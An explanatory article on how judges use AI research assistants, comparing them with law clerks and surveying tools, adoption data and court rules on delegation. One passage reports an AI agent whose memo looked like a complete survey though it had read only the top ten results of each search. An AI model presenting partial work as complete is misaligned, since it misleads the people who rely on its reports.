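# What an AI Research Assistant to a Judge Should and Should Not Do

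## A judge's research assistants, human and machine

An AI research assistant to a judge is a computer system that summarizes case files, finds earlier court decisions or prepares notes for the judge who decides the case. It has no vote and does not sign the decision. Most such systems run on a language model, a kind of AI trained on large amounts of text that produces text in answer to a request, and judges in many countries began using them during the 2020s. Young lawyers have done this work for American judges for more than a century, and political scientists have tried to measure how much these lawyers, who also have no vote, influence the judges' decisions.

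### What a judge reads

A judge in a contested case must decide what happened, unless a jury does that, and what the law therefore requires. The facts must come from the record, which is everything properly before the court in that case, including the parties' filings, the exhibits, the transcripts of testimony and the court's own earlier orders. Judges mostly may not research the facts privately, because the parties cannot answer evidence they have never seen. Records vary enormously in size. A party moving for summary judgment, which asks the court to decide the case without a trial, may attach volumes of deposition transcripts (sworn testimony that lawyers take from witnesses before trial). In Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026), a Washington Post report, the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez estimates that a law clerk needs between half an hour and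 an hour just to put the events of a case in order.

The law comes from statutes and from precedent, meaning earlier court decisions. A judge must follow rulings by higher courts in the same system, but rulings from other states or countries are only persuasive. Much legal argument is about whether an earlier case resembles the new one, so a judge needs to know both the earlier case's holding (the rule on which the outcome rested) and its facts.

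Before a hearing, many judges get a memo that typically sets out the facts, the questions to decide, each side's arguments and the main precedents, often with a recommendation. Johnson, Stras and Black (2014), in *Advice from the Bench (Memo)*, studied the memos that clerks wrote for Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court, who received one in almost every case between 1970 and 1994. Nearly all closed with questions to put to the lawyers. For *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 case over the Watergate tapes, the clerk proposed eleven. Blackmun edited some and asked three in open court. Johnson and colleagues concede that Blackmun might have thought of the same questions unprompted.

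### Law clerks and the rules around them

A law clerk is a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, whom a judge employs to research and draft, often for only a year. Staff attorneys do similar work for a court as a whole and tend to stay longer. Many trial judges have little help of either sort. By contrast, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, Congress paid for a second clerk for each justice in the 1920s, a third in the 1940s and up to four from the 1970s.

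Clerks have a duty of confidentiality that, at the Supreme Court, continues after their justice retires. Conflict rules keep them off cases in which they have a financial stake or once acted as a lawyer. The judge hires and supervises them, argues with them, corrects their drafts and signs the result. Even this supervision has limits. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), one judge worried about glossing over "some nuance that I would have caught if I did the work myself", and expected AI to multiply that risk.

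These duties do not apply to software. Whether a sealed filing stays private depends on the contract with the supplier and on where the data goes. The law professor Amy Cyphert found that judges were worried about confidentiality as well as invented content, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). A judge can also ask about a clerk's background at an interview. Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired liberal "counter-clerks", apparently to hear the other side.

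### How far clerks move votes

William Rehnquist, who clerked at the Supreme Court long before he became Chief Justice, rejected the idea of the clerk as a "legal Rasputin". He thought no experienced judge would drop a considered opinion because a new graduate said so, but he did think clerks could slant the material a justice read.

Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, put the matter to a statistical test. The difficulty is that justices choose their own clerks. A conservative justice with conservative clerks will vote conservatively whether or not the clerks have any effect. Bonica and colleagues got around this by using the hiring calendar. Justices pick clerks well in advance (ten months on average, according to former clerks who answered a short survey), so a clerk's politics can reflect the justice's outlook at the time of hiring but not any shift that comes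 afterwards. The researchers therefore compared each justice with the same justice one term earlier:

*change in share of conservative votes = β × change in clerks' average ideology + the justice's own trend + shifts common to the whole Court + chance*

Here β is the clerks' influence. The 66,209 votes came from cases decided between 1960 and 2009. The ideology scores were based on political donations, and 72% of the 1,599 clerks in the period had made at least one.

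The estimate for β was about 0.01, meaning that a justice's share of conservative votes rose by about one percentage point if the justice's clerks became one standard deviation more conservative. At that rate, a justice would cast roughly 4% more conservative votes in a term with their most conservative set of clerks than with their most liberal. The same comparison gave 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in cases that made the front page of the New York Times and 22% in cases that experts classed as legally major. Bonica and colleagues found almost no effect in the remaining cases.

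The timing of the votes supports the causal reading, since they moved with the politics of the clerks employed that term and showed no detectable link to those of the clerks from the terms before and after. When the researchers predicted each clerk's politics from law school, previous judge and gender instead of donations, they got nearly the same estimate, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero. Gaps in the donation data probably make the main estimate too low, and one simulation put the true effect at about twice the size. An earlier study, Peppers and Zorn's *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, used the party leanings of 532 former clerks and estimated that their effect was about a third as large as the effect of the justice's own ideology. Bonica and colleagues object that with such designs, a justice's own drift over the years can be wrongly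 attributed to the clerks.

How clerks influence justices matters more for an AI assistant than the exact size of that influence. Bonica and colleagues distinguish persuasion, where a clerk changes a justice's mind through argument, from delegation, where the justice leaves reading and research to a clerk who may then stress the facts that suit one side. They favor persuasion because delegation should show up in dull cases that a justice hardly looks at, while the effect appears in important ones. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because a slanted summary is also most likely to change a vote when the arguments are nearly balanced, and would not change it in an easy case. The researchers call their evidence suggestive and say that both mechanisms may operate at once.

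A draft alone can change a judge's mind. As a clerk in 1963, the future judge Richard Posner apparently misunderstood Justice William Brennan's instructions and wrote an opinion reaching the opposite result from the one the justices had agreed on. Brennan and colleagues on the Court found it convincing and changed their votes.

### One memo for seven justices

The Supreme Court picks nearly all of its own cases. Losing parties send it thousands of petitions for certiorari (requests for review) every year, and it hears 60 or 70 cases. Until 1972 each justice's chambers went through the petitions separately. Since then most justices have pooled their clerks. *Certiorari Transparency* (Klein and Smith, 2026) describes the system in detail. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo with a summary, the arguments and a recommendation to grant or deny review. The memo goes to every chambers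 in the pool, where other clerks read it and add a cover note for their own justice. If no justice then asks to discuss the petition, it goes on the "dead list" and the Court denies it without a vote.

Seven of the nine justices belonged to the pool in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10*. The clerks of Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch review every petition independently, which gives the Court a second and third reading. Supporters say the pool avoids duplicated work. Critics say it gives one clerk too much power, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg promised not to "rely solely on a pool memorandum" when a case looked worth taking.

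Johnson and colleagues report a count by Stras for four terms between 1984 and 1992, in which the Court's decisions matched the memo's recommendation more than 98% of the time. That figure by itself is weak evidence that the justices follow the memos, because the Court denies almost every petition. At today's rates, a clerk who recommended "deny" on every petition without reading any of them would agree with the Court about 99% of the time. The rate for memos that recommended granting review is more informative, and there agreement fell to just under 70%. Even that rate doesn't separate the memos' influence from cases where the clerk and the justices simply agreed that a petition deserved a hearing.

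*Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) provides better evidence of how justices use the memos. Among petitions that reached the discussion list from 1986 to 1993, justices followed advice to grant review significantly more often when it came from a chambers ideologically close to their own. They seem to have taken the source's ideology into account, which a reader can do only when that ideology is known. Judges who all use the same AI product have no such label to guide them. The losing party also can't catch a mistake in a pool memo because, as Klein and Smith point out, the memos almost never become public until a justice's papers open, usually after the justice retires or dies.

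### How a language model writes a summary

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Further training favors answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When a judge uploads a file and asks for a summary, the software places the file and the request in the model's input. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the summary is complete.

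So the model writes a new summary rather than copying sentences from the file. With the file in its input, it is far more likely to produce wording that fits the file, so these summaries are usually right on most points. But the basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the pages they describe. Developers can add that check, and newer systems can search and recheck before they answer, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, one judge relayed another judge's account of an AI transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified.

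Case law raises a further problem, because the cases a judge needs are usually not in the uploaded file. A model without access to a database has to produce them from what it learned in training. A legal citation has a rigid form (two party names, a volume, an abbreviated series title, a page, a year), and a model that has processed millions of them can produce a fabricated citation, which is perfectly formed but refers to a case that does not exist. The same process produces correct citations, and training that rewards a confident answer over an admission of ignorance makes fabrication more likely. Another judge in the survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

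Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model writes, the software searches a fixed collection, such as a database of court decisions, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model can then work from real text and link to it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions incorrectly, while commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. The two ranges come from separate studies with different methods, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much retrieval helps. The figures are also old. The second range dates from 2024, and the tools' makers told Wu that their products have improved significantly since.

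Jaitley and colleagues note that giving a tool access to real cases helps prevent invented ones, but the tool can still misstate what a genuine case held. Such misstatements are harder to spot than fake cases because someone has to read the case to find them, whereas looking up a citation exposes a fake in seconds.

### How many judges use AI

In December 2025 Jaitley and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 502 federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738 in active service. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often the research tools built into legal databases. Far fewer (22.4%) used AI tools daily or weekly, and about a third of the users chose "rarely".

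Legal research was the most common single task, with 30.0% of judges using AI for it. Document review came next at 15.5%, but the figure rises to 31.8% if it includes timelines, summaries and other analysis of text or audio. Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to make decisions, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions. Judges reported somewhat more use by others in their chambers (39.8% for legal research), though several said they did not know what their clerks did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use, and 45.5% said their court administration had offered no training.

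When asked about tasks, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", yet only 38.4% had answered "never" for every tool on the list. Fifteen of the judges who said they did not use AI had also reported using a listed tool rarely (seven), monthly (five) or weekly (three). The researchers had deliberately left "AI" undefined. They put the margin of error at plus or minus nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. The 390 judges who did not reply are a larger source of uncertainty. If none of them used AI, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14%; if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, and the direction of any bias is unclear because enthusiasts could have been more willing to reply and embarrassed users less willing. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to describe that group. The sample also excludes state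 courts, where most American judges sit.

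## AI systems now used in courts

Judges report using AI tools that find earlier cases resembling the one at hand, condense the file into a summary or chronology, answer legal questions, or draft the ruling. Many products can do several of these jobs. The amount of work left to the judge varies widely. A judge who receives a list of cases still has to read them and decide whether they fit, while a draft ruling already contains complete reasoning, so a busy judge could sign it with few changes.

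### Similar cases in China

China's Same Type Case Reference system, introduced in 2015, is built on an archive of published court decisions. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, began requiring courts to publish their decisions on a central website, which held 163 million documents by February 2026. The system is a family of related programs, and *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the versions differ from province to province.

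A judge uploads a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) or the record of a hearing, and the software searches millions of judgments for similar cases. One program analyzes how courts decided those cases, and another drafts a judgment. The system can also suggest an outcome, calculate the expected sentence and summarize the usual remedies.

Judges must consider the results because accountability rules require them to decide consistently with earlier cases. According to Ferrari and colleagues, closer supervision of ordinary judges was part of the original purpose. FaXin, a national AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, extends this supervision. It sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and it timestamps every action and ties it to the judge's performance review. In some settings, judges who disagree with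 an AI ruling must explain why in writing. Judges in this position have a personal reason to agree with the software whether or not it is right. Ferrari and colleagues warn that conformity could then reinforce itself, since AI-influenced decisions become training data for later models.

There is little evidence of how well these systems work. Studies of System 206, which helps criminal judges in Shanghai check evidence, found that its benefits were uneven and that judges used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases. Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear how many Chinese decisions involve AI. The archive also has gaps because courts do not publish everything, and nobody has fully accounted for what is missing. Checking every case on a list would not show a judge which cases the archive lacks.

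Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for nonconstitutional matters, uses a similarity search system called Athos to group appeals that raise the same legal question, so that it can settle the question once for all of them. Staff used Athos for 40% of the recurring questions that the court formally recognized in 2020 and 2021. Ferrari and colleagues credit Athos with reducing caseloads and report that the federal government's appeals to the court fell by 11.2% from one year to the next. Other things also changed during the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, Athos caused.

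### Summaries and chronologies

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, usually starts preparing for a hearing by uploading the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and an outline of the parties' claims for him to review. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, also makes timelines this way and has AI summarize transcripts before settlement conferences. She has tried general chatbots as well as the legal products Vincent and CoCounsel. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told the ABA Journal that he uses AI to search long records and summarize testimony. The results cite the record directly, which saves him time, but he advises other judges to double-check everything, as they would a first-year law clerk's work. Citations make it quick to check what a summary contains but are much less helpful for finding what it leaves out.

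The courts in England and Wales have provided judges with Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant, on the judges' own secure platform since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity. Christopher McNall, a tax judge, was the first to confirm in a reported decision that he had used it, in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), which concerned a request for documents from the tax authority. In his explanation, quoted by the barrister Brendan McGurk in *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, McNall said he had Copilot summarize the documents, treated the summaries "only as a first-draft", satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research.

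According to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, McNall also said the case suited this approach because it was a narrow question of case management that he decided on paper, without hearing evidence or judging anyone's honesty. Checking the summaries was feasible because everything he had to compare them with was already in writing, but only part of a judge's work meets these conditions.

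According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, immigration judges' training encourages them to use AI to generate case outlines, indexes of the evidence, timelines and lists of the disputed issues, and to fill decision templates with those lists. The judges may not use AI for analysis, but listing the disputed issues is partly analysis, because a point missing from the list may never get a heading in the decision. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described a use with less of this risk, in which Copilot looks for inconsistencies in a judgment that the judge has already drafted. Judges also use AI to find combinations of details that could identify an anonymous party.

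Hardly any of these systems have a published evaluation. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or development across civil, family and administrative justice, many of them for staff or the public rather than judges. Only seven had any publicly available evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Evaluators mostly relied on users' estimates of the time they had saved. Sargeant found no UK evaluation that tested whether human oversight works in practice, although judicial guidance treats that oversight as the main safeguard.

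### Answers to legal questions

The wording of a judge's question to an AI tool determines how much of the judge's own work the tool is asked to do. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, asks for the controlling authorities in California on a subject, the sort of request a clerk would get. Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida trial court, told Wu that his court asks its tool to "analyze the law based on these pleadings" and receives an assessment of whether the argument rests on good law. Rodriguez gave the example of uploading the whole record of an age discrimination case and asking for any statements that appear discriminatory, a question close to the one he would have to rule on.

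Some judges also ask AI systems for questions to put to the lawyers. Goddard does this in technical cases and finds that the suggestions help her think, though some are "junk". Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, tried a similar exercise at Stanford University. They gave a model the briefs and main precedents in a case and had it write questions that a federal appeals panel might ask. They then showed a conference audience a judge's real question beside one from the model, and people disagreed about which was which. But an issue that took up half the pages in the briefs also took up about half the model's questions, whereas judges often use a hearing to press the parties on what they avoided.

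Newer systems work as agents that plan and carry out a series of searches before they answer. Ho and Martin asked one, Claude Fable 5, whether a federal agency had adequately answered certain objections to its repeal of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the agent located a docket of 88,800 public comments, processed about 1,200 pages of them and produced a memo with precise citations. Ho and Martin then reviewed its steps and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A judge who read only the memo could easily have mistaken it for a complete survey.

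### Drafts from Learned Hand

Learned Hand is an American start-up whose founder, Shlomo Klapper, wants every judge and staff attorney to have an AI clerk. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a year-long pilot of the company's product in February, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge supplies the filings, which may run to hundreds of pages, and can add samples of their own writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The software produces summaries, legal research and drafts of tentative rulings, which tell the lawyers before the hearing how the judge is inclined to decide. The judge is then supposed to check and edit the draft. Judge Jessner has said that she does not rely on AI to decide how she will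 rule.

The pilot gives six civil judges and their research attorneys access under a contract worth roughly $314,000. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying the product under a $10,000 agreement. They use it mostly for research memos and not for tentative rulings. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use it.

It is unclear whether the Los Angeles judges use the tool in live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court is testing it on motions already decided and is months or even years away from adopting such a tool. But the court's executive officer, David Slayton, said the six judges mainly use it to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, which sounds like their ordinary work. The contract permits the court to test it on live cases.

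The contract also covers criminal motions to keep evidence out of a trial and motions for relief after a conviction. Two senior judges told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might one day assess petitions from prisoners who say racial bias tainted their conviction or sentence. One judge who was there feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Klapper and Slayton deny any such plan.

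Officials in Riverside judged possible criminal uses mainly by workload. When Klapper asked which tasks were most burdensome, they suggested criminal matters with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries about criminal use because a mistake could deprive someone of liberty or free the wrong person. Choosing tasks by workload conflicts with choosing them by the harm a mistake could do, because a tool saves the most time on huge records, where a judge has the most trouble checking its work.

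Slayton says the court will evaluate the product every quarter. According to a spokesperson, the court expects the same of it as of law clerks, including accurate research and neutral writing, but the court has not explained how it measures these. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but the company had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilot. Klapper argues that software has an advantage over people because it can be tested this way. He is right in principle, because a tester can run the same file through a program a hundred times with small changes, which would be impractical with a clerk, but courts and litigants can benefit only if they are shown the results.

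### Drafts at scale in Brazil

Brazil has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, and its courts have developed their own drafting tools. They can build on CODEX, a national database that covers more than 337 million proceedings and includes the full text of documents. Ferrari and colleagues describe four of the tools.

| Tool | Court | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro State Court | Draft decisions and legal summaries, based on the case file and earlier decisions |
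| ChatJT | Labor courts | Help with rulings that follow existing labor precedents |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Draft rulings and case assessments, especially in repetitive matters |
| MARIA | Supreme Federal Court | Draft summaries and headnotes for the justices' opinions |

The Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA in December 2024 as part of its electronic case system. MARIA drafts the headnote, the short summary of the decision at the top of an opinion, and a justice edits and approves it. An error in a headnote is less likely to change the result of the case than to mislead lawyers and judges who later read only the top of the opinion. ASSIS carries a more direct risk, because a judge can ask it to draft the decision itself.

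A national regulation of March 2025 requires judges to review AI-generated text before they put it in a decision, and requires courts to enter every AI tool in a central register. Judges had already started using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their own, often through personal subscriptions, for tasks such as summarizing files and comparing witness statements.

Ferrari and colleagues report that the courts mainly want speed and uniformity from these four tools, but they give no measurements of how accurate the drafts are. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the group that wrote the 2025 regulation, so she knows the system from the inside but is hardly neutral about it. Uniformity helps when thousands of cases raise the same settled question, but if the tool misreads the controlling precedent, the same mistake could end up in thousands of rulings.

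### Thirteen early adopters

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports American courts, has looked more closely at how individual judges use these tools. In October and November 2025, its researchers and their partners interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states, from trial judges to chief justices, for about an hour each. According to NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, all 13 used generative AI, as expected of a group it describes as early adopters. All 13 also insisted that judges must remain "the deciders".

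The judges mostly used AI for low-risk work such as speeches, training events and meeting notes. Some had tried it on summaries, questions for oral argument and draft opinions, though they used it for opinions only after deciding the case themselves. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* adds that several treated AI like a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. These judges have a good chance of noticing invented law, but they make little use of the tool on unfamiliar questions, where they would most need help.

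Many of the judges had received a fictitious case, or a wrong description of a real one, from AI. Several had stopped using AI for legal research because checking the answers took as much time as the tool saved. The judges as a group still named efficiency as the main benefit, possibly because the savings come mostly from speeches and notes, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see.

These are anonymous accounts by enthusiasts, and the researchers did not observe the judges at work. NCSC worked on the project with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells legal AI products to courts. The finding that several judges had stopped using AI for research is more credible because it runs against that company's commercial interest.

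### Court-built and commercial tools

Many American judges use AI tools sold by legal publishers. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 38% of federal judges had used Westlaw's AI research features and nearly 21% had used CoCounsel, both owned by Thomson Reuters, while around 29% had used ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

A court that builds its own tool can choose which cases go into it and what it does when its result is uncertain. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did this with VICTOR, an earlier system that checked whether an appeal raised one of 28 recognized constitutional themes. When the evidence was weak, VICTOR returned "inconclusive", and a civil servant made the final determination in every case. But individual judges may not be free to disregard a tool, even when the judiciary controls it. FaXin, which comes from China's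 highest court, reports judges who depart from its recommendations.

The supplier of a commercial tool may learn what the judge is thinking. Ho and Martin point out that the company may still store a user's data after the user switches off training on it. AI companies are also parties to lawsuits, and one that could see a judge's prompts could adjust its arguments to match the judge's thinking. Ho and Martin also worry that a supplier might give judges a different version of its product. They cite Uber, which identified police and regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with "phantom cars" that never arrived.

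Studies disagree on whether legal AI products are more reliable than general-purpose ones. Sargeant concludes that models built for law are more reliable on UK legal tasks. Ho and Martin found the opposite with American research products. In a search for every federal crime in the US Code, a Westlaw tool found less than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and fabricated 121. In August 2026, Ho and Martin compared Claude Fable 5 with Westlaw on state laws about open government meetings. Claude made mistakes but was substantially more complete and accurate on at least seven of ten states, while the Westlaw tool analyzed a pension funding law instead for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee. These were all broad surveys of legislation, which suit agents that can run many searches, so they don't show which product is better for ordinary questions about precedent.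 Ho also directs a Stanford laboratory that has developed its own legal research system. Independent comparisons are rare, partly because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have opted out of other benchmarking efforts.

South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop a sentencing model trained on internal court data. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts have the technical staff for such a project. A court that runs everything on its own machines would also have to use smaller, open models instead of the leading commercial ones.

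One proposal is a "playground" run by the judiciary. The courts would run the interface, manage the logins, keep records of each test, and get access to several companies' models through centrally negotiated contracts. Judges could put the same question to different models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research. The contracts would forbid suppliers to keep the judges' material or train on it, and would require notice of any important change to a model. The system would also record which version produced each answer, because an update can make a result impossible to reproduce. At first, judges could use only public records.

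Stanford runs a playground like this for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. It takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. NCSC's *AI sandbox* has given courts a simpler place to practice. It is based on ChatGPT and keeps users' data in NCSC's protected Microsoft cloud. The judicial playground would also let users compare different companies' models directly, but the models would remain proprietary. As Sargeant notes, outsiders can test how such a model behaves but can't inspect its training data or internal structure. A court might therefore notice that a model's answers changed after an update but be unable to find out why.

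## Where helping a judge ends and deciding begins

Courts that let judges use AI generally forbid them to delegate decisions to it. Delegation here means letting someone or something else make a decision that the law gives to the judge. Bonica and colleagues also applied the word to leaving reading and research to a clerk, which courts have long permitted even though it may affect a ruling. Courts therefore need a way to tell when a judge who relies on an assistant is delegating the decision itself.

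### The argument against delegation

The rule is older than AI. Felsky and Eltis (2024), in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, quote a statement by New York's judicial conduct commission that judges must act "without undue or unauthorized reliance upon non-judges". They then forbid judges to delegate decisions to a law clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program. The argument behind the rule has two premises and a conclusion:

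1. The law gives the power to decide a case to a particular judge, who answers for the decision.
2. The parties are entitled to that judge's own judgment.
3. Therefore the judge may not let anyone or anything else make the decision.

The obvious objection is that judges already sign opinions drafted by their clerks.

Hardly anyone disputes that the power to decide belongs to an accountable person. Draft principles from the Council of Europe reserve judicial authority to the courts, guarantee access to a human judge and state that generative AI output is never binding. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in August 2026, published as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They make judges responsible for every fact and citation in their decisions and bar them from blaming an error on the tool.

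But accountability rules out less than it seems to. A judge who signs a draft answers for every word of it, whether a clerk or a language model wrote it. If accountability were all that mattered, judges could sign anything they were willing to answer for. Accountability also means little if the judge cannot check the text, and Felsky and Eltis warn in a footnote that people may become unable to verify what AI produces as models develop.

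The parties' claim to the judge's own judgment rules out more than the need for accountability and a correct result does. If a judge signs a draft without reading it and the draft happens to be correct, the judge is still accountable, but nobody with the power to decide the case has considered the losing party's arguments.

One Canadian ruling seems to support the opposite view, but it concerned an official's decision, not a judge's. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged an immigration decision that officials had made with input from AI. Justice Brown of the Federal Court held that the decision's validity depended on whether it was reasonable, and that any other approach would "elevate process over substance". Courts allow officials more freedom in how they work than litigants would accept from a judge.

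The comparison with clerks shows that a judge can exercise judgment by reviewing someone else's text. Posner's mistaken draft influenced Justice Brennan and his colleagues, but they read it and made the decision themselves. If they had signed it without noticing that it reached the opposite result from the one they intended, a clerk would have decided the case by accident. So a draft can greatly influence a judge without the judge delegating the decision, provided the judge understands the case well enough to reject a bad draft.

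Some writers rest the argument on what AI cannot do. *The Use of AI in Canadian Courts* points out that judges often weigh information with human and emotional qualities and consider a ruling's wider policy effects, and argues that AI's mechanical decisions do not replicate this. That argument could weaken as models improve, but the parties' entitlement doesn't depend on AI's limits. A litigant can't demand that a case be moved to another judge because that judge is cleverer, and the assigned judge can't hand it over for that reason either. Felsky and Eltis accordingly apply their ban to clerks and programs "regardless of their capabilities".

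The conclusion is hard to apply because a ruling is made up of many smaller decisions, such as which facts matter and which precedent is closest. Quebec's courts forbid judges to delegate the decision "in whole or in part". If choosing the facts that matter is part of the decision, a judge who has a clerk choose them for a memo already breaks the same principle. Felsky and Eltis avoid this result by saying that a judge who consults a clerk on a legal question is not delegating anything.

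Existing practice with clerks therefore can't settle what AI may do. These smaller choices may be harmless to hand over, or judges may already rely on clerks too much, as critics of the Supreme Court's petition pool believe. Some courts also treat help from AI differently from help from clerks. The British Columbia Court of Appeal trusts its law clerks to do research but generally forbids them to use generative AI to support judicial work, according to a survey by the magazine Canadian Lawyer. The clerks may use the AI summaries on CanLII, a free legal database, to find their way around a case, but may not cite them.

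### Rules that list tasks

The simplest way to draw the line is to list what judges may and may not use AI for. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, took this approach in the second edition of its guidelines, released on October 20, 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that an appendix gives specific examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. The first edition, by Felsky and Eltis, mainly aimed to make judges aware of the risks, while the second encourages them to use AI within limits. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who tracks fabricated citations, told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators had been asking him which tasks were suitable. With a list, a judge knows which uses are allowed before starting work, and a court can train its staff to follow the same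 rules.

The guidance for judges in England and Wales also depends largely on the task. The current version, from October 2025, appears in full in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*. The guidance lists AI as potentially useful for summarizing long texts, preparing presentations and handling email. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research except as a reminder of material the judge would already recognize. One rule applies to every task: "Judges must always read the underlying documents."

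The guidance's stated reason for excluding analysis is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment was of the chatbots of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary nevertheless left the guidance in place when it issued a position statement in October 2026. The *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* promises that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". This principle is a more durable reason to exclude analysis than the quality of the chatbots.

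Any task list has the weakness that one label can cover very different requests. "Summarize the witness's testimony" and "summarize the problems with the witness's testimony" are both requests for a summary, but the second requires assessing the evidence. England's rule that judges must read the documents makes up for much of this weakness, because a judge who has read the testimony can tell when a summary distorts it. However, the reading takes up much of the time that the summary was supposed to save.

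Resolution 615, issued by Brazil's National Council of Justice in March 2025, sorts courts' uses of AI into high and low risk. The high-risk uses include evaluating evidence in contested cases and drawing conclusions about how the law or a precedent applies to particular facts. Courts may still adopt tools for these uses but must assess and monitor them more closely. The low-risk uses include transcription, anonymization and drafting supporting text for a decision. Drafting counts as low risk only if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, including how to decide the merits. The same paragraph can therefore be low or high risk, depending on whether the judge or the tool chose the result.

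### Rules that look at the effect

Quebec's guidelines also contain lists of tasks, but section 4.3 adds a test that applies to all of them. A judge must not use AI if the purpose or effect is:

- to determine the legal outcome;
- to assess credibility or interpret disputed facts;
- to interpret the relevance of facts; or
- to formulate the reasons for a decision.

This test is closer to the reason for the ban on delegation because it depends on whether the tool has done the judge's work, whatever the judge called the task. It would flag the request for "problems with the testimony," which a list permitting summaries would allow.

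Before sending a request to the AI, a judge can use an optional worksheet attached to the guidelines to check whether the instructions aim to interpret facts, select what is relevant, draw conclusions, assess credibility or consistency, or steer the reasoning. If any answer is "yes" or "uncertain", the courts do not recommend the use.

The effect of a task is much harder to judge beforehand than its purpose. Suppose a judge asks for a plain description of 40 documents and the assistant leaves out the one that would have changed the ruling. The purpose was innocent, but the omission helped determine the outcome, and the judge has no reason to suspect it. The guidelines advise judges to abstain when in doubt and to check whatever they do use against the source. But a judge who has no doubts won't abstain, and source checks seldom expose an omission.

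Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, argues in *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026) that the guidelines leave judges with almost nothing they can use. He agrees that AI should not decide cases or write reasons. But he objects that the guidelines also forbid judges to give an AI tool their draft judgments or their notes on a pending case, and require them to check the parties' documents for hidden instructions without explaining what check would be enough. Even according to the worksheet, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

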